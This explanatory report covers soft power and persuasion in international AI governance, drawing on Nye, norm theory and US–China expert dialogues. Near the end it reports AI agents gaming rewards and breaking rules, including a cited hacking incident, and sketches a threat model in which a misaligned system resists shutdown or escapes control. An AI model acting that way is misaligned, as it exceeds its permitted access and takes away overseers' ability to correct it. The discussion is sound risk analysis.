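# Soft power and persuasion in international AI governance

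## What soft power means and what counts as a commitment

Soft power is a country's ability to get what it wants from other countries through attraction and persuasion, without threatening or paying them. The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term in 1990. International AI governance is governments' attempt to agree on how to handle artificial intelligence, whose accidents and misuse can cause harm across borders. No world authority can order the United States or China to test a dangerous AI system before its release, or to stop building one, so governments would have to agree to restrain themselves. It is unclear whether argument, example and reputation can persuade them to do so, or whether it takes pressure and money.

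People who work on international AI governance disagree widely about the role of soft power. Some think persuasion can change what states want. Others think safety is already in every state's interest and that talk of a race obscures this. A third group argues that states bind themselves only under pressure or in exchange for payment, and a fourth sees soft power as another tool that states use to compete. Judging between these views requires some terms, many of which come from Joseph Nye.

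### Nye's idea

Nye developed the idea while arguing against the belief, held by many Americans in the late 1980s, that their country was declining as imperial Spain had. A book by the historian Paul Kennedy making that case was a bestseller. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School late in his life, Nye recalled adding up American military and economic strength and concluding that the total left out America's attractiveness, which often led other countries to go along with it.

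The article that followed opens Nye's *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023), a collection of three decades of essays. The article treats power as the ability to change what others do. Armies, money and population are resources that may not produce results. France fell in 1940 even though Britain and France had more tanks than Germany. Iraq later became the standard example. *Soft Power* (2026), an essay on the Middle East's part in the history of the idea, recounts that the United States destroyed Saddam Hussein's regime in weeks but could not make Iraqis accept an American occupation as legitimate.

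Nye describes three ways to change what others do: threaten them (sticks), pay them (carrots), or attract them so that they want what you want. Threats and payments are hard power. He illustrates how soft power differs with the example of a wallet. A robber who points a gun at you can take your wallet whatever you think about it, but someone who persuades you to hand over the money has to change your mind.

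Attraction in this sense includes setting the agenda and writing the rules, which the 1990 article emphasizes as much as charm. A country seldom has to coerce others if they are content to live under the rules it prefers. Nye's examples were the International Monetary Fund and the world trade agreement of the time, which both embodied free-market principles that suited the United States. He also argued that such power was becoming more important, partly because force had grown more expensive and partly because it could not solve a growing number of problems, such as epidemics, drugs and a warming climate. Another of his examples was the Chernobyl disaster, which made the safety of one country's reactors a concern for everyone.

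Where does attraction come from? Nye, in *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge*, names three sources and attaches a condition to each: a country's culture, in places where people like it; its political values, when it lives up to them; and its foreign policy, when others regard it as legitimate. The conditions matter as much as the sources. Nye (2004), in *Soft Power*, a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, reported that three-quarters of Indonesians felt attracted to the United States in 2000 and only 15 percent in May 2003. American culture had hardly changed in three years. American policy had, and in 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let an American division cross the country into Iraq. Carried over to AI, the conditions imply that a government which urges safety testing on others and exempts its own companies will not attract many imitators, however much the world admires its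 universities. (Nye's last writings warned that American appeal was draining away again.)

The foreign-policy writer Leslie Gelb objected that soft power had come to mean almost everything, since armies and money also influence people. Nye answered that Gelb had confused the resource with the behaviour. A military resource can produce attraction, as it did when American forces brought relief to Indonesia after the 2004 tsunami and improved Indonesians' view of the United States. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* uses the same point to criticise the hard/soft distinction itself, which in common usage confuses the type of capability with the way it is used. The criticism is fair, and the remedy is to classify by use. Advanced computer chips are a stick when a government withholds them to force a change of policy and a carrot when it offers them in exchange for a signature.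 A thriving chip industry that foreigners want to copy is a source of attraction.

Nye coined "smart power" in 2003 to correct the impression that soft power alone could make an effective foreign policy. The term means a strategy in which hard and soft power reinforce each other. His model is the Cold War, when American forces deterred a Soviet attack while American ideas undermined communism from within. Small states also combine the two. Singapore armed itself heavily enough to look too hard for its neighbours to conquer, while making itself useful by sponsoring regional diplomacy.

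### The limits Nye conceded

Attraction works slowly. In *Hard Power's Essential Soft Side* (2017), an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Nye gives the example of Alexander Yakovlev, who studied pluralism as an exchange student at Columbia University and decades later advised Mikhail Gorbachev on reforming the Soviet Union. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy adds that the results are hard to measure and rarely traceable to a single policy. The slowness is a problem for anyone hoping to influence AI policy, because AI systems change within months.

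Soft power also depends on the receiver more than hard power does. Attraction needs people who are willing to listen and interpret, and it matters more where power is dispersed. In 2003 Nye contrasted Turkey, where an unpopular United States met resistance in parliament, with authoritarian Uzbekistan, where Washington obtained bases for its Afghan operations far more easily. A dictator can often ignore whether his people like a foreign country. By this reasoning, foreign appeals that work through public opinion should influence Beijing less than they would a democracy. But the Yakovlev case suggests that arguments can work when they reach the leadership through its own scientists and officials.

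Attraction suits general goals better than specific ones. Nye borrowed a distinction from Arnold Wolfers between "possession goals", which are specific things a country wants, and "milieu goals", which concern the kind of world it wants to live in. Soft power helps to spread democracy or open markets but is much less useful for guarding a border. Kim Jong Il's fondness for Hollywood films, for example, was never likely to affect North Korea's nuclear programme. A world in which governments generally expect one another to test powerful AI systems is a milieu goal, while a signed limit on the size of a rival's next system is much closer to a possession goal, so Nye's theory gives less reason to expect attraction alone to produce such a limit.

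### Power over others and power with others

So far power has meant one country getting its way with another. Nye came to think that this was only half the subject. He compared world politics to chess on three stacked boards, with military power on top, economic power in the middle, and problems that cross borders outside any government's control at the bottom. On the bottom board, power over others achieves little, and countries need power with others, which is the ability to reach a shared goal together. For example, if China gets better at cutting its emissions, China gains a capability and the United States also benefits.

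In game theory, a situation is zero-sum if one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two countries bid for a fixed supply of advanced chips. It is positive-sum if both can gain, as when they tell each other about flaws that cause operators to lose control of AI systems. Nye and the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi pointed out in 2009 that the same relationship can be either, depending on what the parties want. For example, two countries that want stability can both gain from a military balance in which neither fears attack.

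Rivals can compete and still both gain, and Nye called the American relationship with China a "cooperative rivalry". He applied this idea to AI by citing the technology expert Richard Danzig, who listed AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as things whose accidental release abroad "could become as much our problem as theirs". Danzig proposed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

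The climate comparison hides a difficulty. Carbon dioxide itself gives nobody a military edge, but the AI capability that creates the shared danger is also what countries are competing for. Nye's essays treat it as both, and the 2021 essay that quotes Danzig also counts China's progress in AI among the significant challenges to American leadership. A serious obstacle is therefore relative gains, the worry that a rival will profit more from a deal even if both sides profit. A joint pause on the largest AI training runs might make both countries safer and still give the one that is behind time to catch up, and the leader could refuse for that reason alone. People who see AI mostly as a shared danger and people who see it mostly as a contest disagree about the incentives countries face.

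### Persuasion, social influence, norms and soft law

"Attraction" is too coarse a word for what happens when governments discuss AI safety, because it doesn't distinguish persuasion from social influence. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or wants through argument or evidence, so that they would act on it even unobserved. Officials have been persuaded if, for example, they read foreign test results showing that an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen, and then quietly order the same tests at home. Social influence changes conduct through praise, shame or the wish to belong, and may leave private beliefs unchanged. The officials would be responding to social influence if they ordered the tests because every other government at a summit had promised to and they disliked standing out.

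Johnston, a political scientist, treated these as two separate processes in a 2001 article on how international institutions socialise their members. He noted that rival theories had neglected both, partly because a change in what a state wants is so hard to observe. The distinction matters because a government that acts from conviction should carry on when no one is watching, whereas one that acts for approval needs an audience and may do only the visible part of the job.

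A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. The usual definition is a "standard of appropriate behavior", which E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* takes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. If governments generally expected one another never to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and thought worse of any that did, that would be a norm. Soft law, by contrast, consists of written undertakings that are not legally binding, such as a declaration at an AI summit that governments will evaluate powerful models. These texts may record a norm, help create one, or be ignored.

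Scholars have long disagreed about why states comply with norms. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel describes two camps. Rationalists explain compliance by coercion, material incentives and cost-benefit calculation, while constructivists explain it by social learning and socialisation. Checkel thinks both explain something important, which is probably right, but this leaves open how much each explains in a given case.

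### A scale of commitment and a test for coercion

It is easy to get a government to say that AI should be safe, so anyone who claims that soft power "worked" has to specify what it obtained. In this report, a safety commitment is a public undertaking by a state to reduce AI risk. There are three levels of commitment.

1. Words. The state declares a belief or an aim, for instance that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should prevent one.
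2. Disclosure. The state undertakes to tell others what they could not easily find out for themselves, such as the results of safety tests or the fact that an AI system has caused an accident.
3. Costly limits. The state gives up something it could otherwise have done, for instance by capping the computing power in a training run, keeping AI out of a class of weapons, or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

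The ranking depends on how much a commitment would burden a state that makes it insincerely. An insincere government can sign a declaration without giving anything up. Disclosure can embarrass it and may give a rival useful information, and a real limit burdens a government whether or not it is sincere. Words still have value because other governments can cite them later and norms often begin with them. Some commitments fall between two steps. The line of communication for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 counts as disclosure if the two governments use it, and as words until they do. The scale ranks only what states promise, not whether they follow through, and a state that keeps a modest promise may reduce risk more than one that breaks an ambitious promise.

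The other half of the problem is deciding whether a commitment came "without coercion". A workable test is whether the state would have acted if it had expected no threat or payment. This test needs three clarifications.

Fear of the technology does not count as coercion. A government that restricts AI because an accident frightened it is responding to evidence, provided that nobody arranged the accident or threatened to cause another. Nye held, however, that extreme deception can be coercive even without violence because it prevents a meaningful choice, so scaring a rival state into a pause with an invented danger does not count as persuasion.

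The benefits of an agreement do not count as payment for joining it. *Status as a Reward*, an essay on international law, distinguishes between the gains from joining a treaty and financial or technical help with complying. A country that signs an AI agreement because it expects fewer accidents is attracted by the agreement itself, whereas one that signs because another government has promised it chips is being paid.

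Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the threat, so the test needs indirect evidence, such as whether states that faced no threat made the same commitment, whether the commitment survived after the threat lapsed or the money ran out, and whether officials had argued for it in private beforehand. None of these settles a case, but together they can make one answer much more likely than another.

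Most real cases will be mixed. Nye told Harvard Kennedy School that people use coercion, payment and attraction at the same time. A single act can also work in two ways. The Marshall Plan, America's financing of Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War, was a payment that also left a generation of Europeans well disposed to the United States. And a powerful state's threats are never entirely absent. When Washington makes a friendly argument about AI safety to a government that buys American chips, both sides know that Washington controls the supply.

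In mixed cases, it is more useful to ask how far up the scale the state would have gone without any threat or payment than to look for a yes-or-no answer. Nye replied to sceptics who say that countries cooperate only out of self-interest that cooperation is a matter of degree, and that attraction affects the degree. For example, a government might have signed the declaration anyway, shared its test results because its scientists had convinced it, and accepted a limit on training only when a rival threatened to cut off its supply of chips. Persuasion would then deserve credit for the signature and the disclosure, and pressure for the limit.

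## The view that persuasion can change what states want

Theories of international politics often treat a state's interests as fixed. Governments are assumed to want security and wealth, and diplomacy only settles how much of each they get. Constructivists, who gained influence after the Cold War, reply that interests are partly made of ideas. A government has to decide what threatens it and what kind of country it wants to be, and others can influence those decisions.

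They often cite Mikhail Gorbachev's turn away from the arms race in the 1980s, when the Soviet economy was failing and the United States was building up its forces. In *Ideas do not float freely*, the political scientist Thomas Risse (1994) accepts that these pressures made Soviet leaders look for new ideas, but points out that the pressures did not determine which ideas the leaders would choose. China's leaders had also inherited a failing communist economy, and they reformed it while keeping the repressive political system. In foreign policy, Western thinking offered Gorbachev at least three doctrines: Ronald Reagan's "peace through strength", NATO's mixture of deterrence and détente, and "common security", a largely Social Democratic idea that neither side could be safe until both felt safe. Gorbachev chose common security, and by February 1986 he was telling his party that security between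 the Soviet Union and the United States "can only be mutual".

When a government has several reasonable options, the people who interpret its circumstances can affect which one it wants. Governments dealing with AI are in roughly this position, because nobody can tell them with much confidence how dangerous the next generation of systems will be, or whether building it first would make their countries safer. Constructivists have described several ways outsiders might supply answers to these questions.

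### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "life cycle" through which a new expectation takes hold among states. It begins with a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Commanders were used to treating captured doctors as spoils of war, and Dunant and his allies had to convince them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning. Campaigners also need an organisation to work from, which in Dunant's case became the Red Cross, and eventually they need governments to take up the cause.

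If enough governments adopt the norm, others follow quickly in a "cascade". The latecomers mostly have different motives. They want to look legitimate to their own citizens, to belong, and to be well regarded by others. So states adopt the norm mainly through persuasion at the start, and mainly through what Johnston calls social influence during the cascade. In the last stage, states internalise the norm and stop discussing it, as they have with immunity for army medics.

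Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted it without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, whereas afterwards countries did so without any. Adoption without domestic pressure is therefore one sign of a norm. Another is that governments make excuses for not complying. When the United States explained why it had to keep landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, because otherwise it would not have needed to explain. By the same reasoning, a norm of testing AI exists once governments that skip the tests feel obliged to say why.

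The theory also includes conditions for a norm to spread, and some of them are discouraging for AI safety. Tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and it matters which states they are. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. The landmine ban spread without the United States because a ban that binds most users still prevents injuries. A limit on the most powerful AI systems would achieve little if the United States and China ignored it, however many countries without advanced AI companies signed up. Campaigners for such a limit therefore need the two governments that are hardest to persuade near the beginning, before many others have adopted it.

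A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms do better if they are clear, fit existing norms, and protect innocent people from bodily harm, with a short chain of events between cause and injury. A rule that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons meets these conditions well. A rule against training systems that might escape human control meets them much less well, since the chain of events is long and no one has yet seen any victims. Many norms never reach a tipping point. For example, many of the people who organised for women's suffrage also ran a powerful temperance campaign, which failed.

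Officials can mistake this account of how norms have spread for a reliable way to spread them. In *To Tango Alone*, written while he was an American assistant secretary of state, Ford (2020) accuses the Obama administration of this error. He says it expected other states to follow American restraint in nuclear weapons, and kept expecting this while Russia and China were modernising their arsenals. He similarly criticises the hope that welcoming China into the community of nations would soften its authoritarianism. Ford served an administration committed to great-power competition, and his cases concern setting an example more than making an argument. They are still good evidence that one government's restraint, by itself, may not persuade any others.

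### Arguing and bargaining

Norm entrepreneurs have to convince others, and Risse's *Let's argue!* (2000) is about how governments could convince each other. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Risse distinguishes several ways that negotiators talk. When they bargain, they exchange demands backed by promises and threats, and what each side wants stays fixed. When they use rhetoric, they give reasons meant to change other people's minds but do not intend to change their own. When they argue, they give reasons and are willing to be persuaded themselves. Each side can then challenge whether the other's claims are true, whether its principles are right and whether it means what it says.

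Suppose two governments are discussing whether to warn each other about AI accidents. If one offers warnings in exchange for looser controls on chips, they are bargaining. They are arguing when one presents evidence that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate cyberattack, the other disputes it, and both leave with a changed view of what they need to know.

Arguing in this sense requires the parties to see the matter through each other's eyes, treat each other as equals in the discussion, and share enough background to have something to appeal to. Critics object that rival states have no such common background and that power always influences their discussions. Risse replies that negotiators can build the background as they go. Almost all East–West negotiations during the Cold War included an exchange of memories of the Second World War. These exchanges helped to establish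 that the other side could be trusted to mean what it said, even though they look like ritual.

One of his two main cases is the negotiated end of the Cold War, including Soviet consent to a united Germany inside NATO. At a summit in Washington in 1990, George H. W. Bush argued to Gorbachev that countries could choose their own alliances under the Helsinki principles, which Moscow had accepted in 1975. Gorbachev agreed, visibly alarming his advisers. This is a striking example of a leader giving way to an argument, although West Germany was also lending the Soviet Union billions of marks that year and Moscow's alternatives were quickly getting worse.

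Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, looked for the same thing in talks on subjects such as child labour, the International Criminal Court and climate change. They found that pure arguing was as rare as pure bargaining, because negotiators constantly mix the two. They also gave up trying to establish whether delegates were sincere, partly because sincerity mattered less than they had expected. A cynical delegate who repeats a slogan can still block an agreement but will seldom shape one. To shape one, the delegate must answer other people's points and appear open to them, and may end up bound by reasons given only for effect. In several negotiations, stronger parties moved towards the arguments of weaker ones.

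Anyone can use their method to test an AI agreement for persuasion by comparing the reasons the parties give for it. If they all give the same reasons, and these differ from what they said at the start, some parties have probably persuaded others. If each gives a different reason, they have compromised. Another sign of persuasion is a powerful government changing both its position and its justification when nothing outside the talks has changed.

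Ulbert and colleagues hypothesise that listeners are more open to arguments when they are unsure what the problem is or where their interests lie. They also expect listeners to give more weight to speakers with recognised expertise or no stake in the dispute, and to arguments that fit what the listeners already believe. They expect arguments to work better for writing common rules than for dividing up something scarce. By that reasoning, two governments could more easily persuade each other to adopt a procedure for reporting AI accidents than to agree on how to divide computing power.

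Scholars disagree about whether privacy helps persuasion. Checkel expects persuasion to be more likely in private, because changing one's mind in public is risky. The social theorist Jon Elster expects an audience to help, because openly selfish reasons are hard to defend in public. Ulbert and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on the audience. Lawyers in court must make a reasoned case because a judge has to decide who is right, whereas a politician on television is mostly rallying supporters. American and Chinese officials who discuss AI in public are more like the politician, which is a reason to expect more persuasion in private meetings.

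### What Johnston found among Chinese diplomats

In *Social States* (2008), Johnston tested his distinction between persuasion and social influence on China's conduct in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000. He chose a difficult case for his theory. China was new to these bodies, its leaders had inherited a hard-nosed view of power from the Mao era, and the agreements concerned weapons, where a concession can leave a country weaker than its rivals. He studied China's diplomacy in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security body for the Asia-Pacific, and on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

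He added mimicking to persuasion and social influence. A newcomer that mimics copies the group's procedures in order to cope, without being pressured or convinced. The three should look different from outside. A state that is mimicking picks up routines and vocabulary. A state responding to social influence makes concessions when the audience is large and it risks standing alone, and its officials worry about the country's image. Persuaded officials say the same things in private as in public and argue for the new view against colleagues at home. Persuasion should be easier in small, informal groups that meet often and have some distance from their capitals, especially for people new to the subject. Social influence works only if the state values the audience's approval.

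Johnston found that, in general, Chinese officials accepted more arms control agreements, and more restrictive ones, as their contact with these institutions grew, and that threats and payments do not explain this well. The most impressive example is the nuclear test ban, which China had denounced for years. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests to America's thousand or more, so a ban would freeze its disadvantage. According to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the test ban talks were the first major negotiations on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. It signed the treaty in 1996. Johnston attributes this mainly to social influence, since obstructing a treaty that most of the world wanted would have damaged China's reputation as a responsible power. He finds signs of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Chinese officials arrived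 suspicious of multilateral security talks and some of those who attended became advocates for them in Beijing.

In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the book, Olson (2012) notes that its evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, in a field that China keeps very secret. An official explaining a concession to a foreign professor has some reason to describe it as a matter of conviction. Johnston acknowledges cases that count against him, such as China's refusal to join the landmine ban. China also gave up less by signing the test ban than it first appears, because it completed a last series of tests before signing, and a quarter of a century later neither it nor the United States had ratified the treaty.

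The test ban nonetheless belongs at the top of the commitment scale, because China stopped testing. If Johnston is right that China signed without being rewarded or coerced, then concern for reputation can sometimes lead a great power to limit its own weapons. The evidence for persuasion itself is more limited, because it rests on a small group of diplomats. It is also unclear how far either finding applies to today's China, which is much stronger and needs other countries' acceptance less.

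Social influence also typically fails in a particular way, by producing weak institutions. In *Deflective Cooperation*, Mantilla studied Cold War talks on conventional weapons to explain why states create such institutions. When states face strong social pressure to set up an institution but still disagree about whether it is worth having, they may settle on a face-saving compromise. That process would be likely to produce an international AI body with a secretariat and an annual meeting but no access to test results.

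### Experts with access to leaders

Governments that are unsure about a technical danger usually ask specialists. Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, agree on what counts as evidence and want the same kind of policy. His best-known case is the clean-up of the Mediterranean. Finnemore and Sikkink recount that ecologists succeeded there partly by persuading governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who no longer had to lobby once they were inside.

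Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists worked out that two enemies could both gain by making surprise attack less tempting. Some of them took posts in the Kennedy administration, and they made this argument to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviets were slow to accept it. When the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, Kosygin thought the argument absurd. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. By then the United States was building its own, which gave Moscow a reason to want limits even if it had not been persuaded.

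Risse traces a similar route for Gorbachev's idea of "common security". The German Social Democrat Egon Bahr introduced it to the Palme Commission, a group of mostly retired statesmen from East, West and elsewhere that began work in 1980. Its Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Arbatov's deputy, Andrei Kokoshin, regularly attended a Pugwash working group where Western researchers explained how to arrange armies so that they could defend but not attack. Even civilian experts in Moscow were quite hostile to this idea at first, and their published views softened only after Gorbachev took power.

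The experts had the ideas ready but could do little with them until a leader was looking for new ones. Risse adds that the structure of the political system matters. In the Soviet Union, few outsiders could reach the leadership, but those who did could change policy quickly. American politics offers many more points of access but also many more people who can block a proposal, so an idea needs a coalition behind it. If Haas, Adler and Risse are right, the experts' own concepts should appear in new policies, and the governments that employed these experts should move earlier and further than the rest.

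### The channels that exist for AI

American and Chinese AI researchers already know one another's work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017, though most American safety research has no foreign co-author. This collaboration is beginning to create the kind of common background that Risse thinks argument requires. Several channels are meant to turn it into advice for governments.

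The International Dialogues on AI Safety most resemble the Pugwash conferences. Since October 2023 they have brought together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about whether they could do these things. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies. The statements are public, but personal contact is the more important route to officials. Chinese officials joined the Beijing meeting, and Xue Lan, one of the Chinese signatories, chairs a national expert committee on AI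 governance. The scientists' agreement is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks, because people who accept such invitations tend to be worried already.

The International AI Safety Report has more official standing. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and about thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to the panel that advised on the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio leads it, and more than 100 specialists write it. It summarises the evidence on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, and it deliberately recommends no policies. It is useful for persuasion because two governments can appeal to it as a source that neither of them wrote. Ulbert and colleagues hold that arguing, unlike bargaining, always needs such an outside authority.

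Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University used the report this way before the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026. Her essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, cites it on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse, then argues that the two governments should discuss AI safety. An American official could check the same pages. However, Xiao speaks for a research centre, so her citation does not show that what the Chinese government wants has changed.

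The Singapore Consensus is narrower, which may make it easier to agree on, since rivals can endorse a list of research priorities without settling how likely a disaster is. In April 2025 Singapore's government invited more than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including staff of leading American companies and Chinese institutes, to agree on which safety research is most needed. They sorted the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems already in use. Singapore is a credible host because it has good relations with both the United States and China and no competing AI system of its own. The consensus reaches officials mainly through the Singaporean government and research funders, and it commits no state to anything.

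Americans and Chinese also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II talks. According to Xiao and colleagues, these talks have covered topics from loss of control to AI-enabled biological threats. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held fourteen rounds on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side has also produced three reports on terminology, which matters because two governments cannot agree to report an "AI incident" if they mean different things by it. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao describes the purpose as building expert consensus "that can eventually support official talks".

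*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) gives a closer view of how such contact works. The three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, presenting at two forums and meeting researchers, industry representatives and officials in private. Their subject was loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and independent for people to oversee. Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre, argued for restraint from both Western and Confucian thought, which is a way to fit an argument to the listener's own beliefs. Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, showed how the methods intelligence agencies use to spot early warnings could apply to AI. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems. They report that some of the trip's most substantive conversations took place in hallways,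 at meals and in side meetings, much as Checkel would predict. They also say they "made the American case", so at least some of this was rhetoric in Risse's sense. Their account does not establish whether they changed anyone's mind, including their own.

These channels meet some of the theories' conditions well. Governments are uncertain about AI, many of the messengers are respected scientists, and there are private settings for discussion. But experts agree only in part. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, points to the dispute between the prominent researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether today's large models can lead to human-level general intelligence. A government that dislikes one expert's warning can find another expert, which was harder in the case of Mediterranean sewage. Scientists' access to decision-makers also varies. In China a handful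 of senior scientists can reach the leadership, while in Washington a change of administration can remove the officials who were listening. Chinese official texts have since adopted some of the scientists' language, but that does not necessarily mean the government's goals have changed.

### Whether attraction can be forced

Janice Bially Mattern's *Why "Soft Power" Isn't So Soft* (2005) disputes the assumption made so far that persuasion and attraction are gentle. She argues that Nye never properly explained why one country finds another attractive. Her own explanation is that people create attraction through language, by getting others to accept a particular description of the world. A speaker can do this by giving good reasons, or by framing the description so that the listener cannot reject it without giving up something central to its self-image. She calls the second method "representational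 force" and regards it as coercion, even though nobody threatens violence or withholds money.

Her main example is George W. Bush's declaration after the attacks of September 2001 that every nation was either with the United States or with the terrorists. A government that thought of itself as civilised and peaceful might have had good reasons to doubt American strategy, but Bush's wording made any government that refused appear to side with murderers. On this account, what looked like attraction to the American cause was partly fear of becoming the sort of country Bush had described.

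The same thing could happen with AI. Chinese officials present their country as a responsible major power. A foreign delegation might tell them that responsible powers report their AI accidents and that only reckless ones hesitate. This would give them little reason to think reporting is wise, but it would imply that China is reckless if it refuses. Johnston's account of the test ban suggests that such pressure can work on China. On Bially Mattern's view, that kind of success would still involve coercion.

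Shame still differs from a material threat. A chip embargo deprives a government of chips whatever it thinks of the country imposing it, whereas criticism harms a government mainly to the extent that it values the critic's opinion. A government can also answer criticism. China declined to join the landmine ban, saying that it had long land borders to defend, but accepted weaker restrictions under another treaty. This let it keep its mines and continue to describe itself as responsible. Weak states can also shame strong ones, which they can rarely threaten. These are good reasons to classify ordinary criticism as soft power.

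They don't cover every case. Nye counted extreme deception as coercion, and a speaker comes close to it by rigging the alternatives so that the target can't refuse without repudiating itself. A fair test is whether the target could refuse, give its reasons and have others hear them. Anyone who wants China or the United States to take AI risks seriously also has a practical reason to use shame sparingly, because officials who come to see talk of safety as a way of cornering them will be less inclined to trust the next scientist who brings evidence.

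## The view that AI safety is a shared gain and the race is partly a story

Governments are easier to persuade if they only need to recognize their existing interests. A state that cares about its own security can fear an AI system that nobody controls without adopting new values. Many critics of the "AI race" therefore argue that restraint is in the self-interest of both the United States and China. They think officials would notice this sooner if politicians and companies stopped describing AI as a contest that one country must win.

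That argument combines two claims, that the danger is shared and that the race is partly a story, and evidence for one does not establish the other. The danger could be shared even if China were racing as hard as it could.

### Why losing control would harm every state

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks for a country that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The country could lose the race, provoke a war with a rival that expects to fall behind permanently and may prefer to fight while it still can, or win and be unable to control what it has built. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new. It makes safety a shared interest, because a system that escaped from an American laboratory would endanger both Americans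 and Chinese.

The worry arises because developers train an AI system by rewarding it for behaving as they want, but mostly do not know why it behaves that way. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues point to AI agents that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, including the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A far more capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could achieve almost none of its goals once off.

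Racing makes this outcome more likely because, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, it leaves less time for safety research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. They therefore know less about safety at every level of capability than they otherwise would. Racing also makes it harder for developers to stop. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when a system is becoming too dangerous to handle, and these warnings are of little use if competition keeps developers from pausing.

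Advocates of racing reply that a lead improves safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment and then offer them terms. This is a serious argument, because safety researchers do learn from more capable systems. But Rendall and colleagues note that the plan works only if China does not attack while it still can, the American government wants to use its lead for safety, and nobody in Washington uses a monopoly on superintelligence to take power at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that perfectly obedient AI would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider. It would not stop a dictator from misusing the system or a frightened rival from starting a war.

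Both papers draw on Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which argues that the main reason for racing is also a reason not to. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Without that advantage, there would be much less reason to race. But the prospect of it would also give a rival a strong motive to attack before anyone finished building the system, and whoever controlled the finished system could threaten their own country's democracy.

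Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds to power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but a system can seek power without succeeding. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. The shared-gain argument holds only if governments consider a loss of control likely enough, even if not certain, to outweigh what they hope to win.

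### The race narrative and its critics

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh began this line of criticism in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety even if nobody was racing yet.

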